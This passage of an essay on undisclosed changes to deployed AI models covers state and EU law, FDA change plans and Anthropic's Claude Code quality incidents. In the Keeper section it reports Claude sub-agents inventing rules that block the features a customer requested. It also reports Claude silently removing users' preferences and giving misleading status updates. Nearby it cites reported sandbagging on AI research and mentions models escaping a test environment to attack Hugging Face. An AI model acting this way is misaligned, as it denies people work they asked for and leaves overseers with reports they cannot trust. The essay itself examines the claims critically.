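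OpenAI's appeal to ambiguity gives it only a limited defense under SB 53. The law excuses a false statement about compliance if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time, but the duty to comply with the framework has no such exception. If the Midas Project reads the framework correctly, an honest misreading would still be a violation. If OpenAI's clarification only explained the old rule, OpenAI had nothing more to publish, but if it narrowed the rule, OpenAI arguably modified its framework and had to publish a new version with a justification. A passage in one model's safety report doesn't obviously meet that requirement.

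Nobody has settled these points. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. As of early December 2026, no finding or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to be public.

The Midas Project made a second set of accusations in September, which are easier to check. OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet the law's requirements. It said there that it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and assign each risk a tier from one to three. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. It said that the Preparedness Framework, which it had used to test these models, was the foundation of its approach,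 and that the newer document explained how its practices fit particular regulations.

That reply is incomplete, because the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment for loss of control. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it seems to have departed from the framework it wrote for the law. If it assigned them privately, it would have to argue that a summary of the results can omit them. The second complaint, about the tiers, is stronger because anyone can compare the promised tiers with the published cards.

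In November the state did sue OpenAI, but over a different matter, a July incident in which experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older unfair competition and public nuisance laws. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the unfair competition law, along with court orders and the surrender of any profits. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" while reassuring the public about its safeguards. The state can therefore sue over a gap between a developer's safety statements and its conduct without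 relying on SB 53 alone.

In August, after the attack, OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### New York and the federal government

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is now nearly a copy of SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

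The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required a yearly audit by an outside firm. Lawmakers removed both provisions and adopted California's framework, transparency report and definitions. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* shows that they also copied the rule requiring each large developer to explain how it decides when a model is "substantially modified enough" to need a new report.

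New York's law still differs from California's in several ways, according to Cooley. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in New York, but normally have 15 days in California. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million in both states, but New York's rises to $3 million for later ones. New York also gives a new office in its Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules, including additional reporting requirements, while California's law gives the agency that administers it no similar power. The New York office could probably set a clearer standard for reporting changes to deployed models.

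Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Federal officials have opposed such state laws, and in March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override them. Congress doesn't appear to have done so by early December. A July 2026 bill, the FRONTIER Act, would instead add federal duties. It would require very large developers to hire licensed independent verifiers with access to unredacted records, and would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. These verifiers could do some of the checking that ARI found missing in SB 53.

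### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers more models than the state laws do. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required the provider of a general-purpose AI model to write technical documentation, including the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and to keep it up to date. The provider must give this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request, and must also maintain separate information for companies that build products on the model.

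The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 55, providers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents.

Little of this documentation has to be public. A developer could record a change in detail and give the record to the AI Office when asked, but leave ordinary users unaware of the change. Such an update could be lawful under Article 53 and still be silent in Abraham and Bucknall's sense.

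Developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories to the transparency chapter agree to update a model's documentation when relevant information changes, including for new versions of the same model, and to keep earlier documentation for ten years. An investigator could use it to work out what a developer knew about a model when a complaint was made.

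For models with systemic risk, the safety chapter goes further and requires a signatory to send the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable. The signatory must update the report if it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. The Code's examples include further training, access to new tools and more computing power at the time of use, so the duty covers more than changes to the weights. If the signatory makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Among the rules in force, this comes closest to stopping a risky silent update before release, though users may never see the report.

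The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025, such as GPT-4.1, have until August 2027 to comply.

### "Substantially modified", "material" and one third

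SB 53 doesn't say how much a model must change before it counts as "substantially modified". Each large developer has to explain in its framework how it decides this. One developer could count any update that raises a model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities, while another could count only a new round of large-scale training. Each would have to follow its own rule, but the second would publish far fewer reports.

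The modification must also be to a frontier model, which the law defines by the computing power used in training, including fine-tuning and other material modifications. System prompts, filters and routing rules are part of the system around the model, so a developer could reasonably argue that changing them never modifies the model, however much the answers change.

SB 53 covers those layers more easily through the developer's framework. A developer that quietly switches off a classifier described in its framework has probably not modified the model, but it no longer complies with the framework. This route covers only protections that the framework describes and that concern catastrophic risk. The 100-word limit that Anthropic added to Claude Code's prompt would meet neither condition, so it would fall outside the law.

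"Material" describes a change by its consequences, so it can cover a change to any layer. In the Code of Practice, a change is material roughly when it undermines the developer's case that the model is safe. SB 53 applies the term to changes in the framework and to false statements. Neither sets a numerical threshold, and the developer is the first to judge whether a change was material, usually with information nobody else has.

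The EU also has a numerical test. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. Anyone with the figures can apply this test, but it measures effort rather than effect. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of data. For a safety classifier with a billion parameters, trained on ten billion tokens, that gives:

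6 × 10⁹ × 10¹⁰ = 6 × 10¹⁹ operations

A third of the training compute of a 10²⁶-operation model is about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, more than 500,000 times as much. A new system prompt requires no training. The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users almost certainly fell far below a third too, because fine-tuning takes much less compute than the original training.

The test also decides when a second company takes over a provider's duties. The guidelines treat a developer's further work on its own model as part of the same model's lifecycle. OpenAI must therefore keep GPT-5's documentation current even if its changes stay below the one-third threshold, but it can't use that threshold to determine when an update is large enough to document. Abraham and Bucknall similarly criticize the threshold for focusing mainly on fine-tuning and leaving out many changes to the deployed system.

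A law can also set a time limit regardless of how much a model changes. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to get an independent bias audit of AI tools they use in hiring, and they can rely on each audit for up to a year. Facchini reports that of four models tested in September 2025, two had been retired a year later, one was no longer available through the same service, and the fourth gave a different pattern of results. Facchini recommends repeating an audit when the model changes, requiring providers to announce such changes, and including the exact model version in every API response. These measures would prevent employers from relying on an outdated audit for months, but someone would still have to decide which changes to announce.

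### Three triggers

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing "material change" with three triggers, each with a different consequence:

- **Capability.** The developer must fully re-evaluate the system if a change moves its benchmark scores past a set threshold, significantly alters what it refuses on a fixed set of safety prompts, or gives it a dangerous ability it didn't have before.
- **Drift.** The developer must update its documentation if the answers to a large set of prompts shift by more than a calibrated amount, even if the system is no more capable. An example is a model that starts breaking the output format that customers' software expects.
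- **Component.** The developer must log and disclose, within a fixed period, any change to system prompts, classifiers, retrieval (the search for documents to add to the input), routing, tools, computing budgets or the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.

The component trigger is the most useful for silent updates because developers know when they have edited a prompt, and the trigger applies whether or not anyone measures the effect. Under this trigger, Anthropic would have had to log Claude Code's 100-word limit promptly, whatever its own tests showed.

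The paper acknowledges weaknesses in its proposal. Its numerical thresholds are illustrative, and someone must still choose which behaviours matter and how much they may shift. Developers might also tune their systems to do well on the test prompts while behaviour on other prompts changes. The paper suggests rotating the prompts and letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, which would reduce this problem but not remove it. The triggers also suit hosted services better than open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter.

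Most developers in the scorecard restrict benchmarking, either directly or through broader bans on competitive use, so outsiders would also need permission to check the results. Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose legally protecting good-faith testing in the public interest, possibly only for testers who disclose their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the developer.

The component trigger also has no minimum size, which seems at least as serious a problem. A developer that edits its prompts every day would produce a log that few customers could use. Anthropic's correction of a spelling mistake, for example, would be listed beside a new refusal policy. A regulator could require a short note on the likely effect of each change, though developers sometimes misjudge that effect.

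The component list also omits the weights and their numerical precision. Abraham and Bucknall place both in the model layer, where a change would have to be disclosed only if it met the capability or drift trigger. If a host rounded a model's weights more coarsely and the tests didn't detect the difference, the host wouldn't have to disclose the change. Adding numerical precision to the list would take little work, since Together AI already publishes it for each model.

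### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with a similar problem in medical software. Normally, a manufacturer must apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A company that retrained its software every few months could spend much of its time applying. In December 2022 Congress explicitly authorized the FDA to approve a device together with a predetermined change control plan, which sets out future changes. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance for AI software, the plan should describe the intended changes, include a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

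Suppose a company sells software that looks for strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners as long as the software still finds 95% of the strokes in a fixed test set and wrongly flags no more than 10% of healthy scans. If a retrained version finds 96% and stays within the other limit, the company can release it without a new application. The plan doesn't permit the release of a version that finds 93%. Finding tumors would be a new use and would need a separate application. Under the guidance, the plan should also explain how the company will tell users about updates.

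SB 53 resembles this system in that a developer must write down beforehand how it decides which changes are substantial, but nobody has to approve what it writes. The AI Act comes closer in its rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Under those rules, a change can be a "substantial modification" only if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment, so providers have a reason to describe likely changes early.

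The FDA's approach would be hard to apply to a whole chatbot. The agency approves a device for a stated medical use, and a test can show how well the device works for that use. People use a general model for thousands of purposes, and an update can improve its legal summaries while making its poetry worse. A plan could work better for a single part of the system. For example, a developer could commit to releasing a retrained biology classifier only if it still catches at least 98% of a set of dangerous requests and refuses fewer than 1% of harmless ones. The developer could then respond to a new jailbreak within hours, and customers would know the worst result to expect on the published test.

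### A new classifier on unchanged weights

Suppose a developer adds a classifier to a frontier model to block questions about making toxins, without changing the weights or telling anyone. The classifier stops most dangerous requests, but the system now refuses 6% of nursing students' harmless questions about drugs, up from 2%. Abraham and Bucknall would call this a silent update if the effect on users is material. The answer is different under the other rules.

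| Rule | Would the developer have to act? |
|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE: report on a substantially modified model | Probably not, unless its own framework counts new filters |
| SB 53 and RAISE: publish a changed framework | Only if the classifier materially changes the protections the framework describes |
| SB 53: no misleading statements | Only if it says something false about its safeguards |
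| AI Act: keep documentation current | Possibly, but in files the public doesn't see |
| Code of Practice: update the risk report | Probably not, because the classifier reduces the risk |
| EU compute threshold | No |
| Capability trigger | Only if the fixed safety prompts reveal the new refusals |
| Drift trigger | Only if answers to the wider set of prompts shift enough |
| Component trigger | Yes, because it changed a classifier |
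| FDA-style plan | It would have to meet the plan's limits and tell users as the plan requires |

The capability trigger could easily miss the change. If the safety test has 1,000 prompts and 50 of them are harmless questions about drugs, a rise in the refusal rate on those questions from 2% to 6% adds two refusals. That raises the overall refusal rate by 0.2 percentage points, which a developer could reasonably attribute to chance.

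Anthropic faced a similar situation when it returned Claude Fable 5 to service in July 2026 with a new classifier and the same weights. It publicly announced the change with a date, though only the component trigger, of all these rules, would clearly have required it to report the change.

The answers change if the developer later removes the classifier to save money. If its framework lists the classifier as a protection against catastrophic risk, the developer violates SB 53 as soon as it stops using the classifier, unless it has changed the framework first. A signatory of the Code of Practice that relied on the classifier to justify the model's safety would have to complete a new assessment before removing it. Neither adding nor removing the classifier changes the weights, but removing it raises the risk of a catastrophe, which these laws are meant to prevent. The nursing students lost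 useful answers when the developer added the classifier, and they would have to seek a remedy for that under consumer law.

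## Deliberate changes, side effects and bugs

Frontier AI laws treat changes according to how much they affect risk, but developers facing complaints usually talk about what they intended. In April 2026, after weeks of complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models." A company can write that honestly and still have made its product worse. Whether its good intentions matter depends on what it promised.

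People can break a promise by accident. Someone who promises to return a book by Friday and forgets has broken her promise. But someone who promises never to lie doesn't break that promise by repeating a falsehood she believes. The promise about the book concerns a result, while the promise about lying concerns what the speaker knows. In contract law, breach usually depends on the result. In England and the United States, a party that fails to do what it agreed has normally breached the contract, however hard it tried. French law also recognizes obligations to use proper means, which a careful party can meet even if it doesn't achieve the result.

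### What the developer knew

When a change makes a system worse, the developer may have known a great deal about it or nothing at all:

- It meant the effect. Anthropic wanted Claude Fable 5's original hidden safeguard to make some answers less useful.
- It accepted the effect as a cost. A developer may want faster answers and know that they will be slightly worse.
- It made the change without foreseeing the effect. A new line in a system prompt may do harm that the developer's tests missed.
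- It did not know that anything had changed. A fault may send requests to the wrong servers without anyone noticing.

It is unclear whether the word "intentionally" covers side effects that someone foresees but doesn't aim for. A surgeon knows that an operation will leave a scar, for example, and philosophers disagree about whether she scars the patient intentionally. The distinction matters less to an AI developer's customers, because the developer can warn them about a loss it foresees as easily as about one it aims for.

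### Claude Code in spring 2026

In its April 23, 2026 account, Anthropic traced Claude Code's problems to three changes. It had accepted a drawback in one, had failed to foresee the harm in another, and had not known what its software was doing in the third.

Anthropic expected a small loss in performance when it lowered the default reasoning effort to medium, a change in force from March 4 to April 7. In its tests, medium effort had given "slightly lower intelligence" on most tasks with much shorter waits. It also made subscribers' usage allowances last longer. Anthropic thought the speed was worth the loss, but later called this "the wrong tradeoff".

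Anthropic announced this change in the release notes for that version, copied in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*. The notes listed medium effort as the new default for Opus 4.6 on the Max and Team plans and explained how to change it. Anthropic also gave its reasons in a dialog inside the product. But the release notes called medium the "sweet spot between speed and thoroughness" without mentioning the loss in the tests, and they didn't name Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic later listed as affected.

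Users could still miss the announcement. In *Claude Code Defaults to Medium Effort Now. Here's How to Fix It*, Chaban (2026) describes noticing shallower plans and missed edge cases before finding the cause, and says Anthropic "quietly changed" the default effort level. Anthropic later added notices at startup and made the effort setting more visible, but most users stayed on medium effort until Anthropic reversed the change.

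The deletion of older reasoning, from March 26 to April 10, combined a deliberate change with an unknown bug. Anthropic planned to delete older reasoning once in each idle session, but the bug repeated the deletion and left Claude with only its latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude also lost the reasoning behind that step. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, partly because an unrelated display change hid it in most sessions.

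One commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* suspected that Anthropic had really wanted to save money and that speed was "a convenient excuse". Saving money might explain the single deletion but not the bug, because the repeated deletions forced the system to reprocess text it could otherwise have reused. Anthropic believes this is why some users' allowances ran out faster than expected.

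The planned deletion may have done some harm by itself. Willison (2026) had 11 old sessions open and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones. Anthropic has not published any measurement of how much a single deletion affected the answers.

Anthropic did not foresee the harm from the brevity instruction, which was in place from April 16 to 20. The instruction limited final responses to 100 words and text between tool uses to 25 words. One of Anthropic's later tests showed a 3% drop, the only loss the company has quantified for any of the three changes.

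Anthropic had some reason to expect trouble, because it knew that Opus 4.7's wordiness made the model better at hard problems. But it tested the instruction for weeks and allowed longer final answers when a task needed them, so the mistake looks more like misjudgment than indifference. Anthropic did less to inform users. The opening summary of its new-feature digest, *Week 16 · April 13–17, 2026* (2026), covers Opus 4.7 and phone notifications but not the instruction.

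InfoQ also cites a Reddit user who reported finding instructions to be brief after Anthropic had withdrawn its word limits. The phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise", differ from those limits, so they may come from another part of the prompt. If the limits had remained, Anthropic's statement that it had removed them would have been false, whatever it intended.

### What Anthropic had said about quality

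Anthropic's assurance of April 2026 resembled two it gave in September 2025, when infrastructure bugs were corrupting answers and sending requests to the wrong servers. On September 9, Anthropic wrote on its status page that it never intentionally degrades quality "as a result of demand or other factors". Eight days later, in its full account of the bugs, quoted by Willison (2025), it wrote, "We never reduce model quality due to demand," and said the same about time of day and server load.

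The 2025 bugs contradicted neither statement, since Anthropic hadn't chosen to cause them. Anthropic denied bad intent but admitted in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) that it had not met its own very high standard for keeping infrastructure changes from affecting the model's output. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the company also conceded that the faults had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

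Claude Code's lower default effort is harder to reconcile with the September 2025 assurance. Anthropic knowingly reduced quality, but its stated reason was that long thinking made the program look frozen, not that its servers were busy. A critic could reply that making usage allowances last longer is a way of coping with demand. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* connects such changes to an industry-wide shortage of computing power. InfoQ reports that Anthropic acknowledged the shortage to Fortune.

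Anthropic has the better argument here. Most readers would take the assurance to mean that Claude doesn't secretly get worse at busy times. The new default applied at all hours, Anthropic announced it, and subscribers could switch back. But outsiders can't check why a company made a change.

Anthropic's broader claim that it never intentionally degrades its models is consistent with the lower default setting only if the claim is read narrowly. If "intentionally" includes drawbacks Anthropic knew about and accepted, and "models" includes their settings, the claim contradicts what Anthropic reported in the same post, that its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at that setting. Anthropic could answer that the better setting was still available. That answer is weaker for the planned deletion of old reasoning, because Anthropic mentions no setting that would have prevented it.

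### The November 2026 accusations

On November 24, 2026, the AI developer Pietro Schirano wrote on X that Claude models "try to sabotage the work at every stage" when people use them for machine-learning research. According to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers' AI projects* (2026), the claim drew nearly three million views. Three days later, a developer who posts as Astropulse compared two image models trained on his work. He had built one with Claude and trained it for 24,000 steps, and the other with Google's Gemini Neon and trained it for only 4,000. He added that Gemini had audited his other projects and found harmful changes by Claude in every one. He said that removing them made the software run 1.6 times faster.

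These claims are weak evidence of sabotage. Comparing one pair of models can't separate Claude's contribution from chance or from differences in the instructions. Removing clumsy code can also make a program faster, no matter who wrote it or why. Breunig (2026) points out in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* that the accusers had published screenshots and descriptions but not full records or repeatable experiments.

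Schirano said Claude would admit to having made a mistake. Breunig replies that a model will almost always apologize to an angry user, even after making a good choice. The more ordinary explanation he suggests is that developers train models to work for long periods without asking questions, so the models make many decisions and don't report them all. In his own experiments, Claude changed several variables at once after an offhand remark, and he largely fixed this by telling it to change one thing at a time. He had similar trouble with GPT and GLM models.

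Two other results suggest a more systematic effect. Faisal (2026), in *Dating App CEO Accuses Claude of Secretly Stripping Skin-Tone Preferences*, mentions an outside test of 189 Claude Code sessions. Claude's coding got worse when testers told it that its work would train a model with no human review. Kowalski (2026), in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work*, reports from Anthropic's system card that Mythos 5.2 gave up without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. These results suggest that Claude can do poorly on AI research for reasons other than lack of skill, but they don't show that Anthropic wanted this.

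### Keeper's code

Jake Kozloski, who heads the matchmaking company Keeper, published more detailed evidence on November 27 and 28. According to Faisal, it includes a timeline assembled from Claude's logs, staff messages and the history of the code.

On October 20, Keeper's head of machine learning asked Claude to include members' ethnicities in the model that predicts attraction, and Claude agreed. About an hour later, a sub-agent (a separate run of the model that handles part of a task) labeled ethnicity a protected trait and blocked its use unless Keeper's leadership approved. Another sub-agent extended the block to skin tone. On October 22, Claude left skin tone out of a shortened update to the leadership. Later that day, it told an engineer in writing that members' skin-tone preferences should stay, while a sub-agent was removing them.

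Kozloski also shared a test in which a member marked light skin and blue eyes as very important, and the system discarded the whole entry, including the eye color. Keeper found that, among members who had written preferences about looks, the system had silently dropped those of about 6.5%.

A test like this is better evidence than an apology, because anyone with the code can run it. It can show that the software didn't do what Keeper's staff had asked. But Keeper chose which records to publish, and it used Gemini, a competitor's model, for the audit. Kozloski also accused Claude of sabotaging a model that estimates IQ, but he was still collecting evidence for that claim. He offered to show the material to independent researchers, but none appears to have reported findings by early December.

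Edwin Arbus of Anthropic answered the accusations on November 27, writing that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work" (quoted in Pearl, 2026, *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*). He attributed some of the reports to "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it has made for itself during a long task.

This fits Keeper's timeline fairly well, since the restriction began as a sub-agent's own rule and then spread. It explains the misleading updates less well. A cautious model could have openly refused to use ethnicity, and Keeper could then have changed the instruction or switched models. Arbus's denial is about what Anthropic trained Claude to do, so it could be true even if training accidentally caused this behavior.

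### Fable 5.2's training limits

Anthropic deliberately limited some of Claude's research skills. On November 9, two weeks before Schirano's post, it announced in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that it had held back certain abilities during training because they could speed up AI development. Breunig quotes Anthropic naming two of them, improving language model architecture and optimizing kernels (the small programs that run calculations on AI chips). In these areas, the new models perform at about the level of the older Opus 5.5.

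Anthropic also wrote that it does not alter these abilities "as the model is being served to users". It discloses in section 1.5 of the system card that it sends requests on a few topics, such as kernels for certain unusual chips, to Opus 5. Arbus repeated the main points to Schirano on November 25.

These limits were deliberate, but they were not a silent update. They came with a new model under a new name, and Anthropic described them in the launch post, whereas it had disclosed Fable 5's hidden safeguard only in the system card. They also can't explain the changes to Keeper's code in October, because Fable 5.2 didn't exist yet.

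Other statements in the launch post could be false without bad intent. Anthropic wrote that it had "ensured" that the limits did not affect related abilities, including programming by AI agents and traditional machine-learning research. Astropulse's image models arguably fall within that description. If repeated tests showed that the training limits had made Claude worse at such work, the statement would be false even if Anthropic had believed it. In *Anthropic承认限制直接加速AI开发的能力*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, 杨 (2026) notes that a launch post can't establish whether the limits work.

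### A model's mistake is not an update

Keeper's timeline describes changes that Claude made to Keeper's software. Even if all of it is accurate, it doesn't show that Anthropic changed Claude. A serious mistake isn't enough to establish a silent update, because a deployed system can make one without having been changed.

Suppose Claude invents an unwanted rule in 2% of long programming tasks. If customers run 100,000 such tasks in a week, about 2,000 will go wrong, and some of the affected customers will complain at the same time even if Anthropic has changed nothing. If an update raises the rate to 10%, Anthropic has changed the model's behavior, whether or not it meant to. Researchers would have to give the old and new versions the same tasks many times to tell these cases apart. Keeper's records aren't enough to tell them apart because they cover a single project.

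Anthropic still has some responsibility for an error that it didn't introduce through an update, because it trained the model and sells it for long tasks. If Claude regularly overrides clear instructions and conceals it, customers could argue that the product is defective or that Anthropic's marketing is misleading. But this evidence doesn't show that Anthropic broke a promise to keep the model the same or to announce its updates.

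### Which promises an accident can break

The statements that developers have made about their models and services differ in what they commit the developer to.

| Statement | What it concerns | Could an accident break it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's six months' notice before a shutdown | A result | Yes |
| Anthropic's promise that the model behind an ID stays constant | A result | Yes |
| Anthropic's very high standard for infrastructure changes | Effort | Only if proper care would have prevented it |
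| OpenAI's "We'll try to communicate" | Effort | Only if OpenAI didn't really try |
| Anthropic's "never reduce model quality due to demand" | The reason for a change | No |
| Anthropic's "never intentionally degrade our models" | Intention | No |

A developer can break a promise about dates or fixed versions by mistake. If an OpenAI engineer entered the wrong date and GPT-4.1 stopped working early, OpenAI would break its promise even though nobody had decided to. Customers want such promises so that they don't have to depend on how carefully the developer runs its systems. An event outside the developer's control, such as the government order that forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, is a much better excuse than a mistake by the developer.

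Whether a bug breaks a strict promise depends on what the promise covers. Anthropic's current promise about model IDs covers the weights and configuration, but not everything else involved in running the model. A routing error that sent requests for one Claude snapshot to a different model would therefore break the promise, while a bug that corrupted the right model's output probably wouldn't.

Announcing a change doesn't excuse breaking a strict promise either. NewReleases shows that the release notes announcing the lower default effort also announced the removal of Opus 4 and 4.1 from Claude Code. Users who had pinned either model were automatically moved to Opus 4.6. Anthropic could argue that its promise covers which model an ID refers to, not how long Claude Code will offer that model. If Anthropic had promised to keep those models available in Claude Code, removing them would have broken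 that promise despite the notice.

### When the duty to tell users begins

A developer can't warn anyone about a fault it doesn't know about, but once it knows, staying silent is a choice, even if the fault began by accident. The developer is then in a position like that of Owens's friend, who warns the activist that he has changed his mind. In both cases, people are still planning around what the speaker told them earlier, and only the speaker knows that it is no longer true. American tort law similarly requires someone in a business deal who learns that their earlier statement has become misleading to correct it before the deal is complete.

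Complaints alone probably don't create this duty, because users complain about unchanged models too, but they do give the developer a reason to investigate. Anthropic began looking into reports about Claude Code in early March 2026 but at first could not reproduce the problems or distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. Users had gathered a good deal of evidence themselves, including Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files. According to InfoQ, the audit found that Claude was reasoning less and had become more likely to edit code without studying it first.

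The duty should begin when the developer has confirmed that answers are worse than users have reason to expect, even if it hasn't found the cause. Anthropic came close to this on September 9, 2025, when it gave the dates of two bugs and the models they affected. It was still investigating other reports and didn't publish a full explanation until more than a week later, but customers could already use the dates to decide which work to recheck.

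In 2026, Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause of the repeated deletions. It fixed the bug on April 10 but did not publish its account until 13 days later. An earlier warning could have helped, because the fault lasted only until the end of a session and users could have avoided it by starting a new one. After the fix, they still needed to know which earlier work to check. According to InfoQ, some users felt "gaslit" by an initial response that implied nothing was wrong. A developer that has denied a problem has an especially strong duty to correct itself quickly, because its denial is misleading people.

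The same duty can apply to a known weakness that no update caused. Arbus said Anthropic already had a name for overcaution. In a post on X after the accusations had spread, he advised users to ask Claude to review and remove the rules it had made for itself. A warning in Claude Code's documentation would reach more of the people who leave Claude to work alone for hours, and they could check for such rules before relying on the result.

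## Whether silence itself is a breach

A developer that promises to announce its updates breaks that promise when it makes one silently. Most developers have never promised so much, but a general argument holds that silence is a breach for anyone who publishes claims about a model:

1. Developers publish claims about a model so that other people will rely on them.
2. Readers reasonably take those claims to describe the system that the developer is serving now.
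3. A silent material change can make the claims false without readers knowing.
4. Whoever invites people to rely on a statement must correct it when it stops being true.

Therefore a developer that makes a material change and says nothing breaches its commitment, even if no document promised notice.

If the argument works, it fills a large gap, because developers' promises about snapshots don't cover filters, routing or default settings, and their published claims often depend on all three.

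### Inviting reliance

The first premise is the easiest to defend, because published claims help developers sell. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that 12 of 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, while only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. It suggests that companies publish capability scores because good scores attract customers.

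Developers might answer that users can't rely on the service staying the same, because the terms of service warn that it can change. A US appeals court accepted a similar defense in the 2020 case *Walleye Trading v. AbbVie* (summarized by the law firm Simpson Thacher, 2020). The drug company AbbVie had announced how many shares it would buy back and at what price, calling the figures preliminary and "subject to change". It corrected them after trading closed. The court asked how such an announcement could "become false or misleading when it is indeed changed".

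The comparison helps developers less than it seems to, because AbbVie attached its warning to the figures themselves and published the corrected figures. Developers use a general clause in the terms of service to warn customers that a change may come, but someone reading a system card can't tell from that clause whether the change has already happened.

### A card with a date on it

A system card is dated and describes a release, so a developer can argue that nobody should read it as describing today's service. Investors lost to this defense in the Seventh Circuit's *Gallagher v. Abbott Laboratories* (2001). Abbott, a healthcare company, filed its annual report on March 9, 1999. Eight days later the FDA sent it a letter threatening severe consequences over quality control, and in November Abbott agreed to pay a $100 million fine. People who had bought shares in between argued that Abbott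 should have corrected the report. The court held that an annual report describes a company at one point in time, and that a company can correct only a statement that was wrong when it was made.

The court treated documents used for selling differently. A prospectus, which describes shares on offer, must be "accurate when it is used to sell stock", so a company must promptly add material news to it. Abbott had sold no shares to these investors, but an AI developer sells access to its models every day. If its sales page links to a card from August, the card still serves as a prospectus in October. The second premise therefore holds for claims the developer still uses to sell the model, but is much weaker for an old card in an archive.

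The cards would be useless to the regulators and businesses that depend on them if readers never assumed that a card matches the current service. A skeptic could still say that careful readers should never assume this, because no developer in the Silent Updates Scorecard lets outsiders check. Facchini describes an audit result as a dated claim about something the provider controls. Readers can't tell from the date when the result stopped being accurate, because only the provider knows that.

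### False, misleading or merely old

The third premise is too simple. A silent change can make a statement about current safeguards false. It can't make a dated test score false, but it can make the score misleading. Someone who reads in October that a model scored 82% in March will probably assume that it would score about the same now, and would want to know if the current figure was 60%. The premise should therefore be that a silent change can make a claim false or misleading.

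Many changes do neither. If the model would now score 90%, the old figure is out of date, but it hardly harms a buyer who relied on it. A faster server or a slightly friendlier tone may not contradict anything in the card. These cases don't refute the argument, which covers only material changes, but they show that it can't support a duty to announce every update.

### Who has to correct what

The fourth premise has support in English law. In *With v O'Flanagan* (1936), the seller of a medical practice told the buyers what it earned. The figure was true at the time but no longer true when they signed. The Court of Appeal called the statement a "continuing representation", which the seller had to correct once it became false. Bigwood (2005), in *Pre-Contractual Misrepresentation and the Limits of the Principle in With v. O'Flanagan*, calls this kind of change "supervening falsification".

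That duty applies while people are deciding whether to enter a contract, so it fits a new subscriber well. Like an express warranty, it is less help to a company partway through a one-year contract.

American courts disagree about the extent of a company's duty to update its statements to investors. In *Good v. Zenith Electronics Corp* (1990), a judge in the Northern District of Illinois quoted an earlier ruling that a company must update a voluntary public statement if later events make it materially misleading. The appeals court above that judge later took a narrower view of the duty. In *Stransky v. Cummins Engine Company Inc* (1995), it separated a duty to update from a duty to correct, which covers statements that were wrong from the start, and in *Gallagher* it insisted on distinguishing the two sharply. According to the lawyers Mendelsohn and Brush (2015), many other courts consider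 a duty to update if the statement is still "alive" in readers' minds.

None of these rules was written for AI models, but the idea of a live statement is useful. A claim on a developer's current product page is clearly live, while one in the card for a model the developer replaced two years ago probably isn't.

Even where the fourth premise holds, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a breach requires a commitment and the argument doesn't include one. The duty to correct looks more like a duty of honesty. In *Briess v Woolley* (1954), Britain's highest court treated a failure to correct a false statement as fraudulent misrepresentation, a wrong that doesn't depend on breaking a contract. Owens's account of promising leads to the same conclusion.

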